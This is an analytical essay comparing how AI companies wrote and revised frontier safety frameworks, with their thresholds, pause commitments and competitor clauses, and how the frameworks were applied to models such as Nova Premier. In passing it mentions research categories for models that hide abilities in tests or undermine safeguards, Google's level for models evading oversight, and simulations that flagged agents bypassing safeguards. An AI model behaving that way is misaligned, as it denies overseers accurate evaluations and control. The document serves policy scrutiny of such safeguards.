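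Naver wrote that it "should only deploy" systems whose safeguards have proved effective, and that some systems for special purposes should not be deployed at all. Its testing schedule is a clearer case of borrowing. Naver's first framework, from 2024, aimed to test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, with computing power as one indicator. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had the same two figures and is the likely source. Naver did not set a capability threshold for the tests to check.

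### Where the wording leaves room

Zhu ranks commitments by the strength of their verbs. "Must", "will" and plain statements of current practice are at the top, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "could", and finally recommendations. Zhu treats a company that promises measures "including" certain items as committed to each of them, while items introduced with "for example" or "such as" are only illustrations.

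Most later companies use strong verbs. Amazon "will not deploy", Microsoft "will pause" and G42 "must" stop, whereas xAI often uses "may". The flexibility comes mostly from other words, such as "appropriate". Amazon promises in five places not to deploy a dangerous model without safeguards. Four of these require "appropriate" safeguards or measures, but the fifth says only that models may not be publicly released "unless safeguards are applied". Read literally, the fifth would allow release with any safeguard, although Amazon surely intends the stricter meaning.

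Lists of examples have a similar effect. Microsoft introduces its security measures for high-risk models as "Examples of requirements". Under Zhu's rule, Microsoft must be able to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, but it need not use any particular measure on the list. Google DeepMind goes further and, in METR's excerpts, considers the risk from a dangerous model acceptable "if, for example" certain conditions hold. It could therefore accept the risk on other grounds too.

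A vague word is less of a problem if the company defines it elsewhere. Meta considers safeguards "sufficient" if they reduce a model's risk to moderate or lower, meaning the model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. Amazon defines success only in part, as preventing attackers from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability. Microsoft defines success for deployment as a low or medium risk grade but doesn't define it for development, so outsiders can't tell what level of risk would force a pause in training.

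The company's own leaders usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, they can accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leaders may judge honestly, but they are also responsible for the company's commercial results.

### The case for discretion, and the reply

The companies have good reason to keep some discretion. Microsoft prefers thresholds written in words because they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still "nascent and evolving", and Meta calls the evaluation of AI models a "nascent science". A safeguard that works today may fail against next year's attacks, and a better one may appear. A company that promised to use a particular filter might have to keep it after it became outdated.

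Tests can also overstate or understate the danger a model poses. A model might cross a threshold in testing but be little help to a real attacker. If the halt were automatic, the company could then lose months of work for no gain in safety. Anthropic allowed for this possibility with cyberattacks by leaving the threshold open until it knew more about the balance between attackers and defenders.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites a warning from the Frontier Model Forum that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. If only one company stops, it may lose customers and researchers without making the world much safer.

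These arguments are much better reasons to let companies choose their methods than to let them choose whether to act. Under its ASL-3 standards, for example, Anthropic could choose its filters and change them as the science improved, but it had to show that realistic attackers were unlikely to get consistent help. It also knew in advance what would happen if it failed. Anthropic made both commitments despite being uncertain about the best safeguard.

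Immature science can even be a reason for a firmer fallback, because a company that can't tell whether its safeguards work has to do something while it finds out. Anthropic's old rule barred it from training equally capable models until it had established that its security was sufficient. OpenAI's 2025 rule for critical models similarly halts further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet the critical standard. Microsoft's promise instead lets development continue until the company decides that it can't control the risk. That decision is likely to take longer the less anyone knows about the safeguards.

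The argument from competition is stronger, because no company can solve the problem alone. But if each company relaxes its rules when a rival does, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that companies may need to coordinate to prevent this. An exception for competition would also be harder to abuse if the company had to announce that it was using the exception and explain the extra risk it was accepting. The exception METR proposed in 2023 included a similar disclosure requirement.

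Amazon may have detailed internal plans despite its vague public wording, and it is sensible to keep some security details from attackers. But Amazon could still promise to stop training stronger models while the weights of a dangerous one are poorly protected. Attackers would learn very little from that promise, since it wouldn't disclose any security measures.

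## How the three leading companies changed the originals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their frameworks since the later companies wrote theirs. OpenAI dropped two of its four risk levels in April 2025, two months after Microsoft published a framework with all four. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier beneath its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and Amazon's framework still has no such tier.

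### OpenAI's version 2

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels and redefined High and Critical by what a model can do. The levels in the 2023 version measured risk, so good safeguards could lower them. In version 2, a High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger. Safeguards no longer lower a model's level, but OpenAI may release a High model once they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

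OpenAI replaced its old limit on release with a review by its Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2023 rules, a model had to score medium or below after safeguards, and the definition of medium was public. Now the group reads a Capabilities Report with the test results and a Safeguards Report, which covers each way the harm could happen, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI examines its safeguards more closely than before, but it decides case by case what standard they must meet.

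Microsoft still uses medium as its limit, so the two companies could now label the same model differently. With the same filters in place, a model could be "High" at OpenAI and "medium" at Microsoft when it is released. A high rating at release would break Microsoft's rule but could be normal at OpenAI.

OpenAI also split its risk areas into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. It measures Tracked Categories whenever it tests a model under the framework, and prepares safeguards for them in advance. It is still studying Research Categories and has no thresholds for them. The table shows what happened to the four original categories.

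| Category in 2023 | Place in version 2 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Meets all the criteria |
| CBRN: biological and chemical | Tracked | Meets all the criteria |
| CBRN: nuclear and radiological | Research | Nuclear weapons work takes classified knowledge and scarce materials, so OpenAI can't study it fully |
| Autonomy: AI research | Tracked, as "AI Self-improvement" | Could speed up AI progress in a way that is hard to follow |
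| Autonomy: long independent tasks and self-replication | Research | The account of how harm would occur is not mature enough |
| Persuasion | Neither | Does not fit the definition of severe harm |

OpenAI added two more Research Categories, for models that hide their abilities during tests and models that undermine their own safeguards. A Research Category can still make the rules stricter. For example, if a model can carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction and is High in any Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a second safeguards report on the risk that the model itself causes harm.

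By 2025, the leading companies were borrowing from each other and from Meta, whose framework came after their first ones. OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable and to meet four other criteria before it becomes a Tracked Category. Meta had published those four two months earlier in nearly the same words, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed its list. In another footnote, OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy.

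OpenAI must halt development of Critical models until it has specified the safeguards they need and has safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. In April 2025, it had not yet written the Critical standard and expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area where another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

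These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's poorly protected model could therefore make OpenAI's own safeguards look adequate without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause or announcing anything.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced this promise with two lists. One covers what it plans to do whatever other companies do. The other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

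| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significantly help expert-backed teams to make novel weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
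| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that the AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research extreme security, log all critical development work, test for misalignment and publish reviewed reports | Make a strong argument covering attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the AI itself |

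The two lists are closest in the first row, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. They differ most in the last row, where the recommendation would require a company to stop even its own chief executive from misusing the model. For that row, Anthropic promises a set of projects and says it can't guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

Anthropic also stopped using AI Safety Levels to set rules for future models. It found lists of required controls too rigid, so it now asks for a strong argument without specifying the method. It still uses the term for its existing protections.

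Two new publications partly replace the old duty. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from its public models and some internal ones. In this report, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk given rivals' models. If comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it.

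### Why Anthropic gave up the duty to pause

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models fell into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials could give better evidence, but they took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

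Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The highest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

Competition made these problems worse. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

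### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 covers three situations that depend on competitors. In the first two, Anthropic commits to delaying both development and deployment as needed.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
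| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. A model that was dangerous only because it helped people make biological weapons would not trigger either duty to delay.

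Neither duty covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies have such models and at least one is careless. Even in the situations the duties do cover, Anthropic would need to know a great deal about its rivals' unreleased models and safeguards. It concedes that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgement.

Anthropic had wanted other companies to copy its practices. Its promise about better safeguards now commits it to trying to match theirs when they are better and affordable.

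### The case against the change

By late 2026, Anthropic had lost support among people who work on AI safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported mounting criticism from a community the company once counted as its closest ally. Critics can easily base their objections to version 3.0 on Anthropic's own documents.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". It replaced the policy two weeks later. Anthropic thus withdrew its promise to act at the threshold when a model was close to it, which is when such a promise is most useful. However, Anthropic had not hidden the problem, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although the policy did not yet require one.

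Anthropic's point about impossible safeguards is also weaker than it looks, because the old policy already covered that case. Under that policy, if Anthropic could not secure a dangerous model, it would not train another one like it. Impossible requirements are a reason to drop the pause only if pausing while competitors continued would make the world less safe, so the argument depends on the claim about competition.

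That claim is plausible, but Anthropic could have addressed it with an exception. OpenAI's competitor clause keeps the normal safeguards as the default and requires the company to announce any departure from them. METR had proposed an exception with a similar structure in 2023. Anthropic, by contrast, now has no duty to delay by default and takes one on only if there is good evidence about its rivals.

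However, a promise that a company doesn't expect to keep can mislead people who rely on it. Governments may postpone regulation because they believe companies will stop themselves. Anthropic has now told them that it may not stop itself, and its Risk Reports should show where its protections fall short of its recommendations. This is more candid, but Anthropic could have been just as candid while setting a firmer default.

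Anthropic's chief executive has gone further than the policy in rejecting a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That condition doesn't mention competitors, but Anthropic alone would judge whether it had been met.

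### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | States that Anthropic may pause in other situations too; clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
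| 3.4, 8 July | Narrows the AI research threshold; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report |

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require it. This restores the possibility of a pause but not the duty to pause. Anthropic called the addition a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had stopped it from pausing.

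The revised weapons threshold is lower in one way and higher in another. Version 3.0 referred to damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while version 3.3 includes damage comparable to it. But significant help from a model used to be enough, and now the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

The AI research threshold proved even harder to define. Version 3.0 described a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean twice as much progress in AI's overall abilities or twice as much output per researcher, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the former. By version 3.4, Anthropic had added an example in which developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 ×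 3 = 9 times. At double that rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Version 3.4 also requires the overall pace of progress to rise. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI only keeps it at the old rate, the threshold is not met, even though AI has doubled the speed of research compared with a world without it. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue without speeding up, and it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The drawback is that a company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers without crossing the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level requires an even faster pace, five times the 2024 rate for several months, though OpenAI would also reach that level if it had an AI agent better than any human research scientist.

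Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to a statement quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), even the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, although their catastrophic risk was low.

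It is unclear how this affects the duties in the appendix. They apply when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and the November announcement concerned the company's expected progress. Even if its next model qualifies, Anthropic has a duty to delay only once it establishes that it has a clear lead or that all its competitors are careful.

*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presents the company's measures as voluntary and unilateral. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so it had not turned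 the delay into a rule.

The delay weakens the claim that a company in a race would lose too much by waiting. But a six-week delay with a planned end is much easier to accept than the pause the old policy could have required, which would have lasted until someone solved a security problem. Anthropic may yet propose something firmer for the industry. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes plans for a policy framework on the speed of AI research.

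### Google's Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a second kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL). A TCL marks an ability that could lead to "significant" harm, while a Critical Capability Level (CCL) marks one that could lead to "severe" harm. Google has set five CCLs and two TCLs. The total of seven levels is the same as in each earlier version.

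| Feature | Tracked Capability Level | Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | CBRN; stealth and situational awareness | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research (two levels) |
| Early warning evaluations | Yes | Yes, with alert thresholds that leave a margin |
| Review before release | An assessment of the remaining risk | The same, with a safety case |
| Recommended security | None specified | Level 2+ for misuse; levels 3 and 4 for AI research |

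A model that could help a small group carry out a limited chemical attack might never reach the CCL, in which case the earlier version of Google's framework would have required nothing. Under the new CBRN level, Google has to assess and reduce that risk before release. The new "Level 2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups to the second level of RAND's scale.

The stealth level, for models that can evade basic oversight, was one of the two that version 3.0 treated as illustrative. Google now promises periodic risk assessments, including for high-risk uses inside the company, and extra safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. However, it can accept the risk without extra safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies.

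Google's new term, "Tracked Capability Level", resembles OpenAI's "Tracked Categories" and Microsoft's tracked capabilities. A footnote in Google's framework lists OpenAI's announcement of version 2 among the sources that informed it, alongside work by Anthropic, METR and the Frontier Model Forum. But "tracked" is an ordinary word, and Google uses it differently. OpenAI applies it to a whole risk area, including the most dangerous abilities in it, while Google applies it to the lower of two thresholds. Cybersecurity is therefore a Tracked Category at OpenAI but has no Tracked Capability Level at Google. Google's two-tier structure is closer to OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, though OpenAI's lower tier already concerns severe harm.

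Google's competitor provision is the least formal of the three. When Google assesses the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider whether another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. If so, Google may conclude that releasing its own model adds little danger.

| Question | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a rival's conduct change? | How strong OpenAI's safeguards must be | Whether Anthropic has a duty to delay | How much risk Google attributes to its own release |
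| Must the company tell the public? | Yes, when it lowers its requirements | Yes, in a Risk Report, if industry-wide risk is high and the comparison helps justify going ahead | No such rule |
| Is there a minimum? | Safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's | Its own plans, but no duty to delay if a close rival is careless | The remaining risk must be "acceptable" |

### Separate documents for the new laws

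California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and the EU code sets out similar duties for companies that sign it. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by writing documents separate from their main policies.

Anthropic keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary policy, partly because the law and the policy define catastrophe differently. In version 3.0 of the policy, the term covers harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The legal definition, which xAI adopted when it revised its framework for California, starts at about fifty deaths or serious injuries. A company can therefore have legal duties for risks far smaller than those its voluntary policy addresses.

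OpenAI's equivalent is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which has the same title as Microsoft's main policy. Microsoft revised that policy when the new laws came in, rather than writing a second document.

Keeping two documents lets a company change its voluntary promises without changing the text it wrote for regulators. It also makes borrowing harder to trace. Google's list of sources includes both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the announcement of Anthropic's SB 53 framework, so companies already consult legal documents when they revise their own texts.

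### Does Microsoft's promise now go further than Anthropic's?

The table assumes that Microsoft and Anthropic each have a dangerous model and have concluded that they can't make the safeguards good enough. It compares Microsoft's promise to pause when it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" a risk with Anthropic's duties in the same situation.

| Situation | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Must pause | Must delay |
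| Close rivals all have strong safeguards for such models | Must pause | Must delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Must pause | No duty, but would "strongly consider" it |
| The model is dangerous only because it helps with biological weapons | Must pause | No duty to delay, but must maintain its ASL-3 protections |

On paper, Microsoft's promise goes further because it doesn't depend on what competitors do and isn't limited to models that speed up research. Before February 2026, Anthropic's duty was narrower than Microsoft's but easier to trigger.

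Microsoft's advantage is smaller in practice because its condition is vague. Its baseline also includes open-weights models, so a careless rival can lower the risk Microsoft attributes to its own model. Anthropic must explain its reasoning in regular Risk Reports and obtain an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Microsoft's framework has no comparable requirement to justify a decision not to pause.

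Microsoft and Anthropic both accepted the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to halt. Microsoft's clause carries out that promise, so it still stands despite Anthropic's policy change. Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise, although the Seoul text lets each company define its own thresholds.

Still, Anthropic had more experience with such a duty than any other company, and its reasons for abandoning it apply to Microsoft to varying degrees. Ambiguous test results would be at least as much of a problem for Microsoft, because its trigger is entirely a matter of judgement. Unattainable security is less of a problem, since Microsoft has not said which attackers its security for critical models must stop. Competition also matters less as long as Microsoft's own models trail the strongest ones, because it could pause them and keep selling other companies' models,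 with little effect on the rest of the industry.

That makes Microsoft's promise easier to believe and less important. A pause matters most, and is most expensive, at the company with the most capable model, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it ever had to pause. If Microsoft took the lead, it would face the same pressure, and it could remove the clause by publishing a new version of its framework within 30 days of the change.

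## Whether the borrowed rules have governed real models

A safety framework governs a model if the company tests the model against it and would act on a bad result. Amazon has tested two models against its three thresholds and judged both to be below them, so it has not yet shown what it does when a model reaches one. Microsoft also tests its models, but two of its 2026 model cards leave out the grades its framework defines.

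### Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier

In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), all Amazon staff, assessed what was then the company's most capable model. They ran automated benchmarks in each domain and then had people examine the model.

For CBRN weapons, Amazon gave Nova Premier two multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge and two tests of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The model did slightly better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on knowledge and much better on procedures. On ProtocolQA, one of the procedure tests, it scored 48 percent, compared with 34 percent for Nova Pro.

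Nemesys Insights, the outside firm, then chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer. Nova Premier refused 17 percent of the prompts, partly deflected another 18 percent and answered the other 78 directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts the model definitely should not answer. Amazon reports a failure rate of 61 percent without stating how many prompts were marked this way in total, but the rate implies the number was probably 72. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

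Nemesys concluded that the model "routinely displayed" an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats, but called the analysis limited and exploratory. The experts graded written answers, whereas Amazon's threshold depends on uplift, and measuring uplift requires a trial with a comparison group. The expert study covered only biology, so it could not have found the kind of help with radiological attacks that Nemesys later found in Nova 2.0 Lite.

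Amazon tested its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with sets of security questions and Cybench's forty hacking challenges, in which a model has to break into a program or website to find a hidden string of text. Nova Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on the questions but solved no more challenges. In the later report on Nova 2.0 Lite, Krishna and colleagues write that both models solved 2.5 percent of the challenges without guidance, or one of the forty.

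Amazon described six of Nova Premier's attempts. In an easy one, the model recognised a compressed program, unpacked it and found the text. In harder ones, it usually outlined a sound attack but stopped before carrying it out. Once, a content filter cut it off before it could write the final exploit. Amazon thought the model's failure to finish the cryptography challenges probably reflected safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge".

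If Amazon is right, the low score is weak evidence that the model is safe, because someone might remove the training or get around the filter. Amazon's maximal capability evaluation is meant to measure the model alone, but a test that the company's filters can interrupt measures the model and its safeguards together.

Amazon's security teams also tried to get the model to write malware that detection tools would miss, and to find flaws in old, unpatched versions of open-source programs. They concluded that its refusals and filters were good enough to meet the framework's requirements. They did not report how many flaws it found, although the threshold is about finding valuable new flaws. No outside group reviewed this part.

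To test Nova Premier's ability to do AI research, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks. In a task to repair a damaged language model, Nova Premier worked out the model's size from error messages, but the repaired version it submitted crashed. In another task, it rebuilt a model from a short list of permitted operations, and the result worked about as well as the one it started from. METR checked six tasks by hand and found that every solution either did not work or was materially worse than the reference solution. It concluded that Nova Premier had not crossed the threshold and that better prompting or modest fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

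Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which copies of the model worked together or competed on research projects. Other AI models judged whether the copies behaved safely, for instance by not bypassing safeguards. The judges flagged something in 56 percent of Nova Premier's scenarios, compared with 33 percent of Nova Pro's. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and decided that none of it crossed a threshold. The simulations were useful safety tests, but they had little bearing on that decision, because the AI research threshold is about whether a model can replace researchers, and a model can behave unsafely without being able to do that.

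METR saw no sabotage or strategic deception in the simulations, but noted that Amazon's filters had been running. It recommended repeating some tests without the filters, which might have hidden what the model could do.

### How Amazon turned scores into verdicts

Amazon did not set a score at which a model would cross a threshold. It compared Nova Premier with Nova Pro and with the usual range for leading models, then sent prompts and answers to Nemesys and METR for assessment. Amazon's own staff made the final judgment on cyberattacks.

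Expert judgement is a reasonable way to decide, since no benchmark can directly measure whether a novice could build a weapon, but the experts also need a standard. Nemesys found one ability necessary for crossing the biological threshold, but Amazon did not explain which others were missing or how Nemesys would have recognised them.

The table compares the scores of three Amazon models with the limits that xAI offered as examples in February 2025.

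| Benchmark | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite | xAI's example limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 82% | 84% | 82% | 65% |
| WMDP-Chem | 63% | 66% | 71% | None |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% | 50% |
| BioLP-bench | 10% | 23% | 24% | 20% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| Cybench, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 30% |

Nova Premier scored above three of xAI's four biological limits and just below the fourth. The comparison is rough, because xAI meant the limits for models with safeguards and never adopted most of the limits. Still, results that were compatible with release at one company could have been a reason to hold back a model at another.

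Amazon's summary is also broader than the outside findings. Amazon reports that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release, but METR had judged only one of three thresholds, and Nemesys had found that the model often answered questions it should have refused.

A warning level below the threshold would have given Amazon a category for the Nemesys result. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a model that had reached neither of two cyber levels, both named as in Google DeepMind's framework, but had crossed the early warning alert for one of them. Amazon has no such alert, so its framework required nothing more once Nova Premier was below the threshold. Amazon did promise more rigorous tests for future models, and it kept that promise for weapons by moving from 120 prompts to a study with nearly 800 participants.

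### Nova 2.0 Lite and Ergo

Amazon's cyber tests also improved with Nova 2.0 Lite. Testers connected the model to practice networks on Hack The Box, a training site for security professionals, and let it work alone, then with extra context, then alongside a person. The only improvement they found over the human baseline was a marginal one in cloud security. On Cybench, Krishna and colleagues reported a gain of 7.5 percent, by which they meant percentage points. The model went from solving one challenge without guidance to solving four.

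Amazon also partly addressed METR's earlier concern. It gave METR information to help rule out that its testers had badly underestimated the model, and METR said this made it more confident in the results.

Both evaluations came out after the models. Amazon released Nova Premier on 30 April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*, and published the evaluation in July. AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2* dates the release of Nova 2.0 Lite to 2 December 2025, eight weeks before its evaluation. Amazon may well have finished the tests before each release, as its framework requires, but outsiders could not check the verdicts when customers began using the models. Amazon also did not date the Nemesys study, so it's unclear whether the extra radiological filters were in place when Nova 2.0 Lite came out.

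Amazon promised similar reports on other Nova models as they became generally available, so the promise does not cover previews. In mid-2026, systems-analysis.ru still listed Nova 2 Pro as a preview, with early access for some customers.

Little can be inferred about Ergo, Amazon's open-weights model, from the verdicts on the Nova models. Amazon gives Ergo a score of 74.2 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, slightly above the 71.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On FrontierML, a machine learning benchmark, Ergo scored 24.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 57.5. Ergo therefore looks far from able to replace a research staff, but a model that programs this well needs a new verdict on cyberattacks. Amazon has presented Ergo mainly through its results in coding, science and office work, and it is unclear whether the company has published a verdict on any of the three thresholds.

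### Microsoft's model cards

Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model for finding and fixing software flaws, on 27 July 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) includes no grade for the model on the company's four-level scale, even for cyberattacks.

Microsoft still tested the model thoroughly. Its red team began with "leading indicators of cyber capability", including malware generation and the development of complete exploits. It then ran automated attacks on the safeguards using more than a million jailbreak conversations, had security experts try realistic scenarios, and invited an independent assessor. Microsoft also limits the model to approved customers of one security product.

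The card uses two of the framework's terms with different meanings. The framework's "leading indicator assessment" relies on general benchmarks, but the card's indicators were tests of cyber skills. The independent assessor reported no "critical-severity" findings, but that term rates the problems found, not the model, so a model with no critical findings could still be high risk.

The missing grade may not break any rule, because the model may be too small for the 2026 framework to cover. If it is too small, Microsoft restricted its first specialised cyber model under its general AI rules.

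MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's main reasoning model, is a more likely candidate for the framework. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it has a trillion parameters, uses 35 billion of them at a time, and scores 87.7 percent on LiveCodeBench. Magic would have had to run a full set of dangerous capability tests on a model that scored above 50 percent on that benchmark. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* doesn't grade the model's risk on Microsoft's own scale either, and refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations.

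The grades became more important in November 2026, when Microsoft announced MAI Cyber 2 Flash. Microsoft says the model beats the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical in cybersecurity, on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost per task (Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026)). One benchmark can't show that the two models are equally dangerous, and the earlier Microsoft model failed every task on ExploitGym, a test of writing working exploits. But when a company claims to match a Critical model at a cyber task, readers need to know how it graded its own model.

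### xAI and Meta

xAI did connect a model to its framework. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, the company assessed dangerous abilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework that it had adopted in December. It covered safeguards against misuse and loss of control separately.

Neither of the two numerical limits then in force measured a dangerous ability, so no score on a hacking or virology test could have put Grok 4.20 over either one.

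Meta's published scores come closest to those of the leading companies. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* lists a score of 51.9 percent for its model on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 49.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three scores are more than double the average for expert virologists. By publishing the report, Meta kept a promise it made in its 2026 framework. For a model this capable, the decisive question is whether Meta thinks the model could substantially contribute to a biological threat scenario, which a benchmark score can't settle.

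Amazon, Microsoft and xAI are not known to have declared that any of their models crossed a threshold.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after Nova Premier was released but before that model's evaluation was published. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) record in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic declared the threshold crossed provisionally, as a precaution, and kept that position for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

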